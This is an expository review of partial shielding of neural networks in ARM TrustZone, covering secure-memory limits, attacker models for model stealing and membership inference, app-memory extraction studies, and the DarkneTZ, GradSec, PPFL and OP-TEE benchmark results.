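# Shielding part of a neural network in ARM TrustZone against weight theft from device memory

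## What sits in a device's memory and what TrustZone isolates

Partial shielding is a family of techniques for protecting a company's neural network on devices that belong to other people. An app that recognises faces or transcribes speech without an internet connection needs the whole network on the phone, and whoever controls the phone can then copy it. Partial shielding puts some of the network into an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates so that the device's ordinary operating system cannot read its memory. The rest of the network runs outside the enclave, on the ordinary processor or a graphics chip. On a phone the enclave is usually TrustZone, a security extension from the chip designer Arm. Most phones contain it, according to *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019). Researchers began proposing partial shielding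 designs for TrustZone in 2019, and much of the work since then consists of attacks on them.

### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. These lists are the network's activations. The first is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the last holds a score for each possible answer. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, an early TrustZone system, write the work of one layer as

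a(l) = f(W(l) a(l−1) + b(l))

Here l is the layer number, a(l−1) is the list of activations from the previous layer, W(l) is a table (matrix) of weights, b(l) is a list of offsets called biases, and f is a simple fixed function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same each time the network runs. Applying the formula to each layer in order, from first to last, is called the forward pass, or inference.

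Multiplication by W(l) is linear and accounts for most of the storage and arithmetic. In a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, n inputs and n outputs require n² weights but only n biases. One layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it needs nearly 16.8 million weights, which take up 64 MiB at 32 bits per weight. Convolutional layers, the main layers used in image recognition, are also linear. They slide a small set of weights across the whole picture, so they hold fewer weights than a fully connected layer but still do a great deal of multiplication.

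The function f is non-linear and takes little compute. The most common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has no weights. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that non-linear operations made up about 1.5% of VGG-16's computation on a single processor thread.

Many defences also use the fact that linear operations distribute over addition: W(x + r) = Wx + Wr. An enclave can therefore add a secret mask r to the activations x, let an untrusted chip do the compute-heavy multiplication, and subtract Wr from the result to recover Wx. This does not work for ReLU, because ReLU(−3 + 5) is 2 but ReLU(−3) + ReLU(5) is 5.

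Encrypting the model file does not prevent theft, because an ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, rule them out for phones because they require too much computation. An app with an encrypted model therefore decrypts it before the first forward pass, leaving the plain weights in ordinary memory. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, extracted models from this memory while Android apps were running. Keeping weights secret during use requires memory that the rest of the phone cannot read.

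### How TrustZone divides the device

TrustZone splits a chip into two worlds. The normal world runs Android or Linux and ordinary apps. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few programs for sensitive jobs such as managing keys or unlocking copy-protected video. The two worlds share the processor cores, but each core runs in only one world at a time.

TrustZone separates memory by marking every access as secure or non-secure. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) suggests thinking of this marker as an extra address bit, so secure address 0x8000 and non-secure address 0x8000 are two different places. While a core is in the normal world, all its addresses translate to non-secure ones, so even an attacker with full control of Linux has no instruction that reads secure memory directly. Secure-world software, however, can read both kinds of memory.

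The secure and normal worlds share a phone's main memory. A circuit called the TrustZone Address Space Controller enforces the division between them, using a short list of memory regions and which world each belongs to. Only secure-world software can change the list. Some cheap development boards lack this circuit, including the Raspberry Pi 3 Model B, as VanNostrand and colleagues point out, although the trusted operating system they used officially supports that board. A prototype on it can give useful timings, but its "secure" memory doesn't have this hardware protection.

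That trusted operating system is OP-TEE, an open-source project that grew out of proprietary software at ST-Ericsson and now belongs to TrustedFirmware.org. Programs that run on it in the secure world are called trusted applications. To catch tampering, OP-TEE checks each one's signature before running it. An ordinary app that requests a service from a trusted application is called its client application.

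When a trusted application holds one layer of a network, the client application first opens a session with it and writes the incoming activations into a shared buffer, which both worlds can read. A Linux driver then executes a special instruction, the Secure Monitor Call. According to OP-TEE's *Core* documentation, this instruction passes control to the secure monitor, a small program with the highest privileges on the chip. The monitor saves the normal world's register contents, restores those of the secure world and passes control to OP-TEE. The trusted application copies the activations into secure memory, computes the layer there and writes its output to the shared buffer. Another Secure Monitor Call then switches the processor back to the normal world.

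The shared buffer has to be in non-secure memory because the normal world can access only that kind. An attacker who controls Linux can therefore read whatever passes through the buffer. The layer's weights stay hidden, but its input and output activations are exposed unless the enclave masks or encrypts them.

OP-TEE also depends on Linux for jobs such as reading files and deciding when a trusted application gets processor time. The trusted application therefore receives its encrypted weight file through the normal world, then decrypts it in secure memory with a key that never leaves that memory. A hostile operating system can stall this process, but Arm accepts that risk, reasoning that a stall denies the user a service without leaking anything. TrustZone has had flaws, but most work on partial shielding assumes its isolation is sound.

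### Why the whole model does not fit

Secure memory is sized for keys and small programs, which makes it hard to run an entire network in the secure world, the obvious defence. According to Arm, the part on the processor chip is typically a couple of hundred kilobytes. Phone and board makers also reserve part of main memory, usually when the device starts, and the size of that part then stays fixed.

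Published figures for the size of TrustZone's secure memory vary with the board and its settings. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) gives a maximum of 3 to 5 MB. VanNostrand and colleagues had roughly 7 MB for a trusted application under the 2019 version of OP-TEE. Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ on a HiKey 960 board with 4 GB of memory, of which 16 MiB was secure and 14 MiB was available to the trusted application.

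By Tramèr and Boneh's count, the weights of VGG-16 take up about 550 MB at 32 bits each, some 37 times what the HiKey board could offer. Even its 4,096-by-4,096 layer alone would not fit. Language models need far more memory. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, give 7.5 GB for the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights and biases), at only 8 bits each, which is about 500 times the HiKey allowance. Networks built for phones also need too much memory. VanNostrand and colleagues cite 630 MB to run MobileNet-v2, and *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) reports that lightweight networks need much more than existing enclaves provide.

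A device maker could reserve several gigabytes at start-up, but other apps would permanently lose that memory. Claiming it on demand is slow because the address space controller can protect only a few regions, typically about eight, and each must be one contiguous block of physical memory. On a phone that has been running for a while, free memory is scattered in small pieces that the operating system must first bring together. On a board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use, Wu and colleagues needed 6.44 seconds to obtain a contiguous 8 GB, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request of the same size.

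The enclave needs less memory if it runs the network in parts. VanNostrand and colleagues considered loading one encrypted layer at a time into the enclave, computing it and then discarding it, with oversized layers split into smaller groups of neurons. Unencrypted weights would never leave secure memory, but the enclave would have to decrypt the weights again for each forward pass, and the processor would have to do all the multiplication.

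Phones do their heavy neural-network work on accelerators: graphics chips (GPUs) and neural processing units (NPUs). Existing phones assign the NPU to the normal world at start-up. Its driver is large and keeps its own record of the chip's state, so moving the chip back and forth between worlds is awkward. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the Linux driver for one such NPU, with the parts of Linux it relies on, is more than 60,000 lines of code. A designer who moved the driver into the secure world would have to trust all of that code.

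Without the NPU, a language model is slow to respond. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), needed 30.06 seconds of computation on the processor before its first word of output, compared with 1.94 seconds on the NPU. Wang and colleagues measured 164 seconds on the processor for a similar model with a 512-token prompt. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) still describes running an entire leading language model in an enclave as impractical, although the systems of Wu's and Wang's groups do run smaller ones there by enlarging secure memory on demand and temporarily giving the enclave access to the NPU.

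### Intel SGX and how it differs

Papers on partial shielding often state that full shielding slows a model by a factor of 50. Zhang and colleagues cite *Slalom* for this figure, where Tramèr and Boneh compared a GPU with Intel SGX, the enclave technology in some of Intel's desktop and server processors. Many experiments in this field ran on SGX, which differs from TrustZone in ways that affect how far their results apply to phones.

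Whereas TrustZone splits the machine in two, SGX lets a program create an enclave, which the processor protects from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The processors of 2018 reserved 128 MB for enclaves, considerably more than the TrustZone boards above. A program that needed more could swap data in and out, but this slowed it severely. SGX also encrypts enclave memory. TrustZone by itself does not, so it does not protect against an attacker who physically taps a phone's memory chips. An SGX enclave can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement that lets a distant party check which code is running inside. Mo and colleagues suggest adding attestation to DarkneTZ through a separate protocol. In these conventional forms, neither technology extends its protection to a GPU.

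SGX and TrustZone also usually serve different purposes. SGX on a server mostly protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine, while TrustZone on a phone protects a company's model from the customer. Mo and colleagues warn against using SGX timings to predict the speed of small devices, and the same caution applies to the factor of 50. Measurements of what an attacker learns transfer better between enclaves, since they depend mainly on which weights and activations are exposed and much less on the type of enclave that hides the rest.

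### Shielding a part, and measuring what leaks

Partial shielding is a compromise between these limits and secrecy. The designer keeps the shielded part of the network in the enclave and leaves the offloaded part where the accelerator can run it and an attacker can read it. The designer can split the network between layers or separate out the non-linear operations, which need little computation. Zhang and colleagues observe that these designs generally assume the offloaded part reveals little more than the network's outputs already reveal.

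Researchers test that assumption with two attacks. In model stealing, the attacker uses exposed weights, the victim's answers to queries, or both to build a copy, called the surrogate model, that behaves like the private network, called the victim model. Researchers usually measure success by the surrogate's accuracy on the victim's task. Companies often make a private model by further training (fine-tuning) a public base model that anyone can download, so the attacker may be able to start from the same one.

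In membership inference, an attacker who has a particular record, such as a photograph or a medical file, tries to determine whether the victim model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on patients with one disease, identifying a patient's record as training data reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because networks tend to fit the examples they were trained on more closely than new ones, for instance by giving higher scores to their answers on those examples. An attacker who can look inside the network can also use its activations and its gradients, which measure how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

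Neither score means much without a comparison, so experiments report two baselines. In the unshielded baseline, or white box, the attacker can read every weight. In the fully shielded baseline, or black box, the whole model sits in the enclave and the attacker sees only its answers, which Zhang and colleagues restrict to a label, such as "cat", without a confidence score. A surrogate with 60% accuracy is a good result for the defender if the fully shielded baseline also allows 60%, but a bad one if that baseline allows only 20%. A partial defence aims at most to match the fully shielded baseline, because a useful model has to give answers, and those answers leak some information.

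## What the attacker is assumed to read, know and ask

How close a partial defence comes to the fully shielded baseline depends on the attacker. Mo and colleagues designed DarkneTZ against an attacker with full control of the normal world, who could be the phone's owner, a malicious app or a compromised operating system. They trusted the enclave completely and assumed that the company trains its model in private and delivers the shielded layers to the phone securely. Later papers keep this basic picture but make different assumptions about what the attacker can read, already knows, can ask and wants, so a defence that holds under one paper's assumptions can fail under another's.

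### Access

The app's installation file is the easiest thing for an attacker to obtain. Anyone can download and unpack it, then copy the weights if the developer did not encrypt the model. Encryption stops this attacker, but not one who can read the phone's memory while the app is running. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, a 2024 survey by Nayan, Guo and colleagues, calls the first attack app-based and the second device-based. It also describes communication-based attacks, which intercept data moving between parts of the device, and model-based attacks, which use only the model's answers to queries.

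Because the weights are fixed, an attacker can copy any layers left outside the enclave in plain form from a single snapshot of memory. Some designs therefore use weight obfuscation, in which the enclave disguises the offloaded weights with a secret transformation, or key, whose effect on the results it can undo with little computation. An attacker may gain more against these designs by watching for longer. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) considers an attacker who records every array of numbers that crosses the enclave boundary and everything the GPU computes from it.

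According to Zhou and colleagues, the enclave usually replaces the key every few rounds so that the attacker cannot build up observations under a single key. But each new key also gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights. Their attack combines all the versions the attacker has collected, the number of which they call T. Refreshing the key therefore protects the weights only if all T versions together reveal little more than one does.

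An attacker who controls the operating system can change data as well as record it. Saini and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept and change anything that passes between the enclave and the GPU. Such an attacker can replace the activations sent to the enclave with other numbers and see what the enclave returns.

### Knowledge

Papers also differ on how much the attacker knows about the network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Zhang and colleagues expect an attacker to work out the architecture, or an equivalent one, from the offloaded part and the model's outputs. Saini and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole architecture and every detail of the defence except the secrets inside the enclave. Cryptographers usually make the same assumption when they judge a scheme, and it suits partial shielding because every customer receives the same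 app and anyone can study it.

Small details of the design can help an attacker. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) attacks ArrowCloak, an obfuscation scheme that multiplies each column of a weight matrix by a secret factor before disguising it further. The attack uses the range from which the scheme draws those factors.

The public base model helps the attacker much more. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker who has the base model already has a rough copy of the victim's model. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the defences published up to 2023 and found that none had been systematically tested against an attacker with such public material. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that most companies will fine-tune because training a language model from scratch costs too much. They expect the attacker to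 identify the base model by fingerprinting, which matches a model's traits against those of known models, and then download it.

A company that trains its own model from scratch, or never publishes the one it starts from, would deny attackers a public model to use. In Liu and colleagues' main setting, the attacker needs the exact version of the public model that the company fine-tuned. Saini and colleagues' attack needs no public model, because it exploits secret noise that the enclave reuses.

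Attackers may also know something about the training data. Mo and colleagues tested membership inference on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. They gave the attacker 25,000 training images, marked as members, and 5,000 test images, marked as non-members, to learn from. They then tested the attacker on 10,000 of the remaining images, half of them members. Few real attackers would already hold half of a private training set, but this attack did not use a public base model.

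### Queries and answers

The attacker queries the model by running it on inputs and uses the answers as labels for training the surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of queries to less than 1% of the size of the training set, which for CIFAR-100 would mean fewer than 500 images. Zhou and colleagues set a similar limit, as do Wang, Dong and colleagues.

Limiting the attacker to a few hundred queries helps measure how much they gain from the exposed weights. Zhang and colleagues say that stealing a fully shielded model usually takes tens of thousands of queries, so an attacker with a few hundred learns little from the answers alone. If the surrogate is still accurate, most of its accuracy must come from the exposed weights.

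The limit is less convincing as a prediction of how attackers will behave. The owner of a phone can run an offline app all day without a server counting the queries. The enclave could count them itself, and collecting suitable inputs takes some effort, but neither guarantees a ceiling of 1%. An attacker who made more queries would do better against every design, including full shielding. Liu and colleagues avoid the issue because their attack needs no queries.

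A model's confidence scores help an attacker with membership inference more than its labels alone do. To justify assuming that the attacker sees only labels, Zhang and colleagues checked the three most downloaded Android apps for each of eight common tasks. All 24 apps returned only a label and treated the score as an intermediate result.

This survey shows that apps can work without releasing scores, but an attacker who reads memory can also see intermediate results. The scores stay secret only if the enclave computes them and releases just the label. A design that shields only the first few layers computes the scores outside the enclave, where this attacker can read them.

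### Goals

An attacker who wants the exact weights has the hardest task. Saini and colleagues set that goal, aiming to recover the enclave's secret keys and rebuild the original model. Most other papers ask only for a surrogate that works about as well as the victim. Zhou and colleagues define this as a game in which the attacker collects T disguised versions of the weights and a budget B of labelled examples, then produces a surrogate. The attacker wins if

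accuracy of surrogate ≥ accuracy of victim − δ

where δ is the shortfall the attacker will tolerate. Both accuracies come from the same test set.

A thief usually needs only a working surrogate. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that the thief can sell it or use it without paying. An attacker can also search it for inputs that fool the original. This matters for apps that rely on a model for security, such as those with liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 of the 1,468 machine-learning apps they identified, and one such model appeared in 81 apps.

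Membership inference harms the people whose data trained the model more than it harms the company's sales. A defence can work well against it without preventing model stealing. For example, keeping the last layer in the enclave hides the scores that reveal the most about membership but leaves the rest of the weights readable.

Saini and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to alter the model's results without the enclave detecting the change. This attack targets the integrity of the computation and can succeed even if the weights remain secret.

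### Honest but curious attackers and side channels

Wang, Dong and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all describe their attacker as honest but curious, a term from cryptography. Such an attacker runs the software as designed but records what passes through the device and tries to work out the secrets from it. The attacker may read the GPU's memory but does not send the enclave false results.

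A phone's owner could tamper with the data as well as observe it. Assuming that the attacker only observes strengthens the finding of a paper that presents an attack, because anyone who can also tamper can still use the same attack. But it narrows the claim of a paper that presents a defence, since a scheme that withstands an observer might reveal its key when someone feeds it altered data.

Some designs try to detect tampering by mixing in test inputs for which the enclave already has the correct results. Wang, Dong and colleagues rely on integrity checks from earlier work so they can focus on the weights. But Saini and colleagues found a way around the checks in two systems, Soter and TSQP.

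Almost all of these papers leave out side channels, which are indirect signals from a computation, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic radiation. The groups led by Zhang, Saini, Liu and Zhou exclude them explicitly, while the other two treat the enclave's contents as unreadable. One reason is that a side channel could expose a fully shielded model as well, so it would not show whether splitting the network had done any harm. Side channels also have their own literature and practical difficulties, some of which *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) documents with experiments on a commercial accelerator. Because side channels are left out, even a perfect score against the fully shielded baseline assumes that the enclave is secure.

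The following table compares the attackers in six papers. "Versions seen" refers to disguised versions of the same weights under different keys.

| Paper | Access | Prior knowledge | Queries and data | Output seen | Versions seen | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues (DarkneTZ, 2020) | Whole normal world, including activations and gradients | Membership of half the training images | No query limit stated | Confidence scores in some tests, hidden in others | None; weights are not disguised | Training-data membership |
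| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | Offloaded part | Public base model; architecture or an equivalent | Under 1% of training data | Label | Not considered | Working surrogate; membership |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues (*Game of Arrows*, 2025) | Everything outside the enclave; honest but curious | Public base model | Under 1% of training data | Answers used as labels | One | Working surrogate |
| Saini and colleagues (February 2026) | All traffic between enclave and GPU, with power to change it | Full architecture and protocol; no public base model needed | Repeated runs | Not specified | One; the secrets stay fixed | Exact secrets and weights; undetected tampering |
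| Liu and colleagues (ArrowRevelio, August 2026) | Disguised weights; honest but curious | Exact public base model; architecture | None | None needed | One | Working surrogate |
| Zhou and colleagues (Collapse, September 2026) | Everything crossing the enclave boundary; honest but curious | Public base model | Usually under 1% of training data | Answers used as labels | T | Working surrogate |

The attackers cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest, so a designer who wants to rule out all of them has to consider each separately. Zhou's attacker sees more than Liu's but also needs more. Saini's can tamper with traffic but does not need the public base model that the other 2026 attacks depend on.

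### Evidence from apps and memory

Researchers have repeatedly extracted models from installation files. Nayan and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Xu and others collected 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. Only 19.2% of those models were encrypted, and 39.2% were obfuscated.

Sun and colleagues examined a larger sample of 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Of the 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, 602 (41%) did not encrypt them. In one of the Chinese stores, 360 Mobile Assistant, 66% of the machine-learning apps used encrypted models, compared with 26% on Google Play.

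To see whether encryption helped, they then tried to read decrypted models from the memory of 82 apps. They got the model running in 29 of these and extracted it from 18, a success rate of 62% (they give it as 66%). Most of the other 53 apps went untested, so they can't be counted as safe. Some would not install, for instance, and some required a local phone number or bank account. The researchers had also picked the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models, so 62% is not an estimate for all apps.

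The researchers deliberately used simple tools and attributed the 11 failures to those tools' limits. The 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps because developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers. The extracted models they list were small (20 MB or less) and mostly handled faces, identity cards and photographs.

Larger models can also be recovered from memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for forensic investigators, who may need to examine the model in a crashed self-driving car. The tool reconstructs the network from snapshots of main memory and GPU memory. It recovered all 30 models in the study, the largest with about 94 million parameters, and the copies tested for hidden backdoors were exactly as accurate as the originals. The slowest recovery took just under six hours.

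That result bears directly on partial shielding, which leaves the offloaded part in the same GPU memory. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the models ran unobfuscated on two widely used frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Many phone apps use more compact or proprietary software. Weights alone may also not be enough to run a customised model. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) points out that earlier extraction methods did not recover the program code needed for reuse. Still, proprietary formats are not a reliable barrier. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reverse-engineered a network that a closed-source compiler had turned into machine code.

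Evidence for more elaborate attacks is weaker. Nayan and colleagues reproduced eight of the 25 published extraction attacks they list. Fifteen had no public code, and they could not get the code for the other two to work. They reproduced three of the four attacks on app files and memory, but only two of the 14 that intercept communication or side-channel signals. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about how companies deploy the models.

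Model theft also gets more attention in research on defences than in research on attacks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about half of the defences dealt with theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues had to build their own versions of the defences they tested, as did Wang, Dong and colleagues, so their results apply to the published designs and not to particular commercial apps.

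These studies show what researchers can extract, not whether thieves do it. Thieves do have a financial motive. Sun and colleagues report that one supplier, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, and they estimated that developing a comparable model would cost about $770,000. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a model licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. They suspected that some of this use was illegal, but a company can copy a licence file without extracting a model from memory.

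## Keeping the last layers in TrustZone, 2019–2020

Two groups began designing TrustZone protection for neural networks in the summer of 2019. VanNostrand and colleagues wanted to hide a company's whole model, including its architecture, from the phone's owner. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues wanted to protect the people whose data had trained the model, and in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019) they proposed shielding only the last few layers. Mo's group developed that proposal into DarkneTZ in 2020.

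### Running the whole model in pieces

VanNostrand and colleagues did not build a complete system. Besides loading one layer at a time, they considered loading small groups of neurons, but each group still needs every activation from the previous layer. If those activations don't fit in secure memory, the enclave has to encrypt some of them, store them in ordinary memory and decrypt them again for every group.

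Their third option, branched execution, changes the network itself. The designer splits the later layers into independent branches, so that each neuron depends on only some of the neurons before it. The enclave then needs fewer weights and activations at a time. They suggested running the early, unbranched layers in the normal world, which has room for the large arrays that image networks produce at that stage. This partial shielding would have given up part of their goal, because the phone's owner could read the early layers' weights.

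VanNostrand and colleagues used LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, to estimate the overhead of working one layer at a time. On a Raspberry Pi 3, one forward pass in the normal world took 8.23 milliseconds. Switching between worlds 22 times, twice for each of 11 layers, would add about 1.7 milliseconds. They estimated that decrypting the 191,790 bytes of model files would add another 31.4 milliseconds, for a total overhead of four times the original running time.

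That figure may be too high. The measured time to decrypt one block of data was 163.7 nanoseconds, but the calculation multiplied it by the number of bytes instead of the number of blocks. If a block was 16 bytes, as in the AES cipher, decryption would take about 2 milliseconds and the total overhead would be less than half the original running time.

### Which layers remember the training data

Mo's group started from the idea that some layers memorise more about individual training records than others. To measure this, they trained VGG-7, a small image classifier, on one half of a standard image collection (S) and kept the other half (T) unseen. For each layer, they made two copies of the trained network and retrained only that layer. They retrained one copy on S alone, which encouraged the layer to memorise those images, and the other on both S and T.

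They then calculated each copy's generalisation error, the gap between its performance on the two halves:

ε = average error on T − average error on S

A large gap makes training images easier to tell apart from new ones. The exposure risk of the layer is

R = (ε_s − ε_b) / ε_s

where ε_s is the gap for the copy that saw only S and ε_b is the gap for the copy that saw both halves. A risk of 0.63 means that showing the layer the other half of the images closed 63% of the gap.

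Mo and colleagues found that the first layer had the lowest risk on all three image collections they tried. Risk rose through the network and peaked at the last convolutional layer, at 0.63 for handwritten digits and clothing pictures and 0.5 for small colour photographs. They suggest that early layers detect generic features, such as colours and corners, while later ones hold details that can identify a particular image. They measured how much a layer can memorise when retrained by itself, which is only indirect evidence of what an attacker could extract from it.

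They also built a prototype with Darknet, an open-source neural-network library written in C, on a Raspberry Pi 3, whose 16 MiB of "secure" memory lacks hardware protection. They moved layers into the enclave, starting from the output end, until it was full. It held four layers with weights. Fine-tuning then took 1.94% longer on the digits and 1.62% longer on the photographs, with no significant change in power use. They left testing with a membership inference attack for future work.

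### Why gradients reveal membership

The attack they had in mind came from Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training records, which pushes the gradients for those records towards zero. A record the network wasn't trained on tends to produce larger gradients. An attacker who can read the weights can calculate the gradients for any record and train a second network to tell from them whether the record was used in training.

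A model's gradients can reveal which examples were in its training data even when its outputs reveal little. Nasr and colleagues attacked DenseNet, a publicly available image classifier that was 82% accurate on new images. Using only the output scores, their attack correctly determined whether an image was in the training data 54.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Using the gradients raised this to 74.3%.

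They also compared the layers of another classifier, AlexNet, to see which leaked the most:

| Layer | Attack accuracy from the layer's output | Attack accuracy from its gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Fourth to last | Not reported | 72.6% |

The ranking agrees with Mo's broad finding that later layers expose more, and it supports using scarce secure memory for the end of the network. But the differences are small. An attacker who could read the second-to-last layer's output but not the last layer's would lose only half a percentage point.

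### How DarkneTZ works

DarkneTZ runs layers 1 to l of an L-layer network in the normal world and layers l+1 to L in the enclave. The company encrypts the enclave layers before delivering the model to the phone, where the trusted application decrypts them inside secure memory. VanNostrand and colleagues recommend a different key for each combination of device and model, so that one leaked key does not decrypt every customer's copy.

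When the app receives an image, its normal-world part computes layers 1 to l and passes the resulting activations, a(l), through the shared buffer to the trusted application, which computes the remaining layers. An attacker can read a(l) but not later activations.

The trusted application also normalises the last layer's output before returning a result. If that result is a full list of scores rather than just a label, hiding the last layer's weights does not stop attacks that use only the scores.

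DarkneTZ can also fine-tune a model on the phone, which requires a backward pass. This calculation starts with the error in the model's answer and works back through the layers to find out how each weight should change. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, which presents a later system called GradSec, sets out the arithmetic. In the notation used earlier for a layer, and for one training example, it is

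δ(L) = a(L) − y

δ(k) = (W(k+1)ᵀ δ(k+1)) ⊙ f′(z(k))

gradient of W(k) = δ(k) a(k−1)ᵀ

Here y is the correct answer, δ(k) is the error signal at layer k, and z(k) is that layer's result before the function f is applied. The symbol ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, f′ is the slope of f, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Each layer's error signal depends on the next layer's, so the calculation has to begin in the enclave, which holds the last layers. The trusted application compares the output with the correct answer, updates layers L to l+1 and passes an error signal to the normal world through the shared buffer. The normal world uses it to update layers l to 1.

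The same dependence explains why hiding the last layer weakens a gradient-based attack on a finished model. Without a(L) and W(L), the attacker cannot calculate the first error signal or carry it backwards. The attacker therefore cannot calculate exact gradients for any layer, even those whose weights are readable, but could still train a substitute last layer and use it to approximate the gradients.

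### What the DarkneTZ experiments found

DarkneTZ measured processor time, memory use and power consumption on a HiKey 960 board, using two small and six large image classifiers. Hiding only the last layer reduced the accuracy of membership inference to roughly that of guessing and added about 3% overhead. Filling the secure memory with as many layers as it could hold raised the overhead to at most 10%.

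Those percentages are relative to the same network running unprotected on the same processor. If a phone ran the rest of the network on a much faster accelerator, the few layers left on the processor would take a larger share of the total time.

DarkneTZ's privacy result is harder to generalise. It shows that hiding the last layer defeats the attack as its designers ran it, but the activations entering that layer pass through ordinary memory, and on AlexNet they leaked almost as much information as the final scores. An attacker who concentrated on those activations might do better.

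GradSec's tests give another reason for caution. They score attacks by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating members of the training set from non-members. Shielding the last layer of LeNet-5, a five-layer network, lowered the AUC only from 0.95 to 0.85, and shielding the last four layers helped little more. On AlexNet, shielding all three fully connected layers at the end lowered it from 0.79 to 0.59.

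GradSec, however, gave its attacker an advantage. It simulated the enclave by deleting only the shielded layers' gradients from the attacker's data. This fits a phone that is still training the model, where the normal world receives an error signal and an attacker can observe its weights changing. With a finished model, the attacker would first have to find a way around the missing last layer.

### Training on many phones

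GradSec was designed for federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model on their own data. Each phone sends its weight changes to a server, which combines them and returns an updated model. An attacker on one phone therefore sees successive versions of the model. The attacker can subtract one version from the next to estimate the gradients that other people's data produced.

Mo, Haddadi and colleagues (2021) argue in *PPFL* that shielding only the last layers is not enough in this setting. Early layers' gradients can let an attacker reconstruct the training images, and gradients can also reveal private properties of the data. PPFL, which they built on DarkneTZ, therefore trains every layer inside the enclave, one at a time. Once a layer is trained, it moves to the normal world and stays fixed while the next layer trains. The last layer can remain in the enclave permanently.

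In tests on two image classifiers, PPFL reduced all three kinds of attack to about the level of guessing. Against AlexNet, the precision of membership inference (the share of records labelled as members that really were members) fell from 87.4% to 50.6%. Training every layer this way took at least three times as long as ordinary federated learning, but Mo and colleagues found that training only the first few layers was sometimes enough to match its accuracy.

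Training in an enclave can also take a long time to set up. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, shielding LeNet-5's last layer made one of GradSec's training cycles 212% longer. Nearly all of the increase came from the 4.68 seconds needed to allocate secure memory before training began, while the computation took about 2.2 seconds, almost the same as without shielding. An app that keeps its shielded layers loaded would allocate this memory only once, but a phone would have to allocate it again when it joins a new training cycle.

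### Why other measurements were much slower

Swapping layers in and out of the enclave costs far more than leaving a few of them there. At Northwestern University, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, tested the layer-at-a-time approach that VanNostrand and colleagues had proposed. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, using a Raspberry Pi 3. The following results are for batches of 100 images, with the memory taken up by the images themselves subtracted:

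| Layers in the enclave at once | Training time | Average secure memory | Peak secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal world) | 352 seconds | – | – |
| All three | 400 seconds | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| Two | 8,410 seconds | 2.00 MB | 4.51 MB |
| One | 5,972 seconds | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

Running the whole network in the enclave slowed training by 13%, or by 11% with batches of 50. Swapping layers in one at a time made training 15 times slower than keeping all three in the enclave. Loading two at a time was slower still, because a flaw in the program caused unnecessary swaps. With batches of 50, loading two at a time took 31 times as long as keeping all three in the enclave.

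Average memory use fell, but peak use rose because the program copied each layer into a buffer at least as large before moving the layer between the enclave and encrypted storage. This roughly doubled the memory the layer needed. The choice of network also limited the savings, since the first of its three layers holds 50,176 of its 52,544 weights and removing the other two frees very little space.

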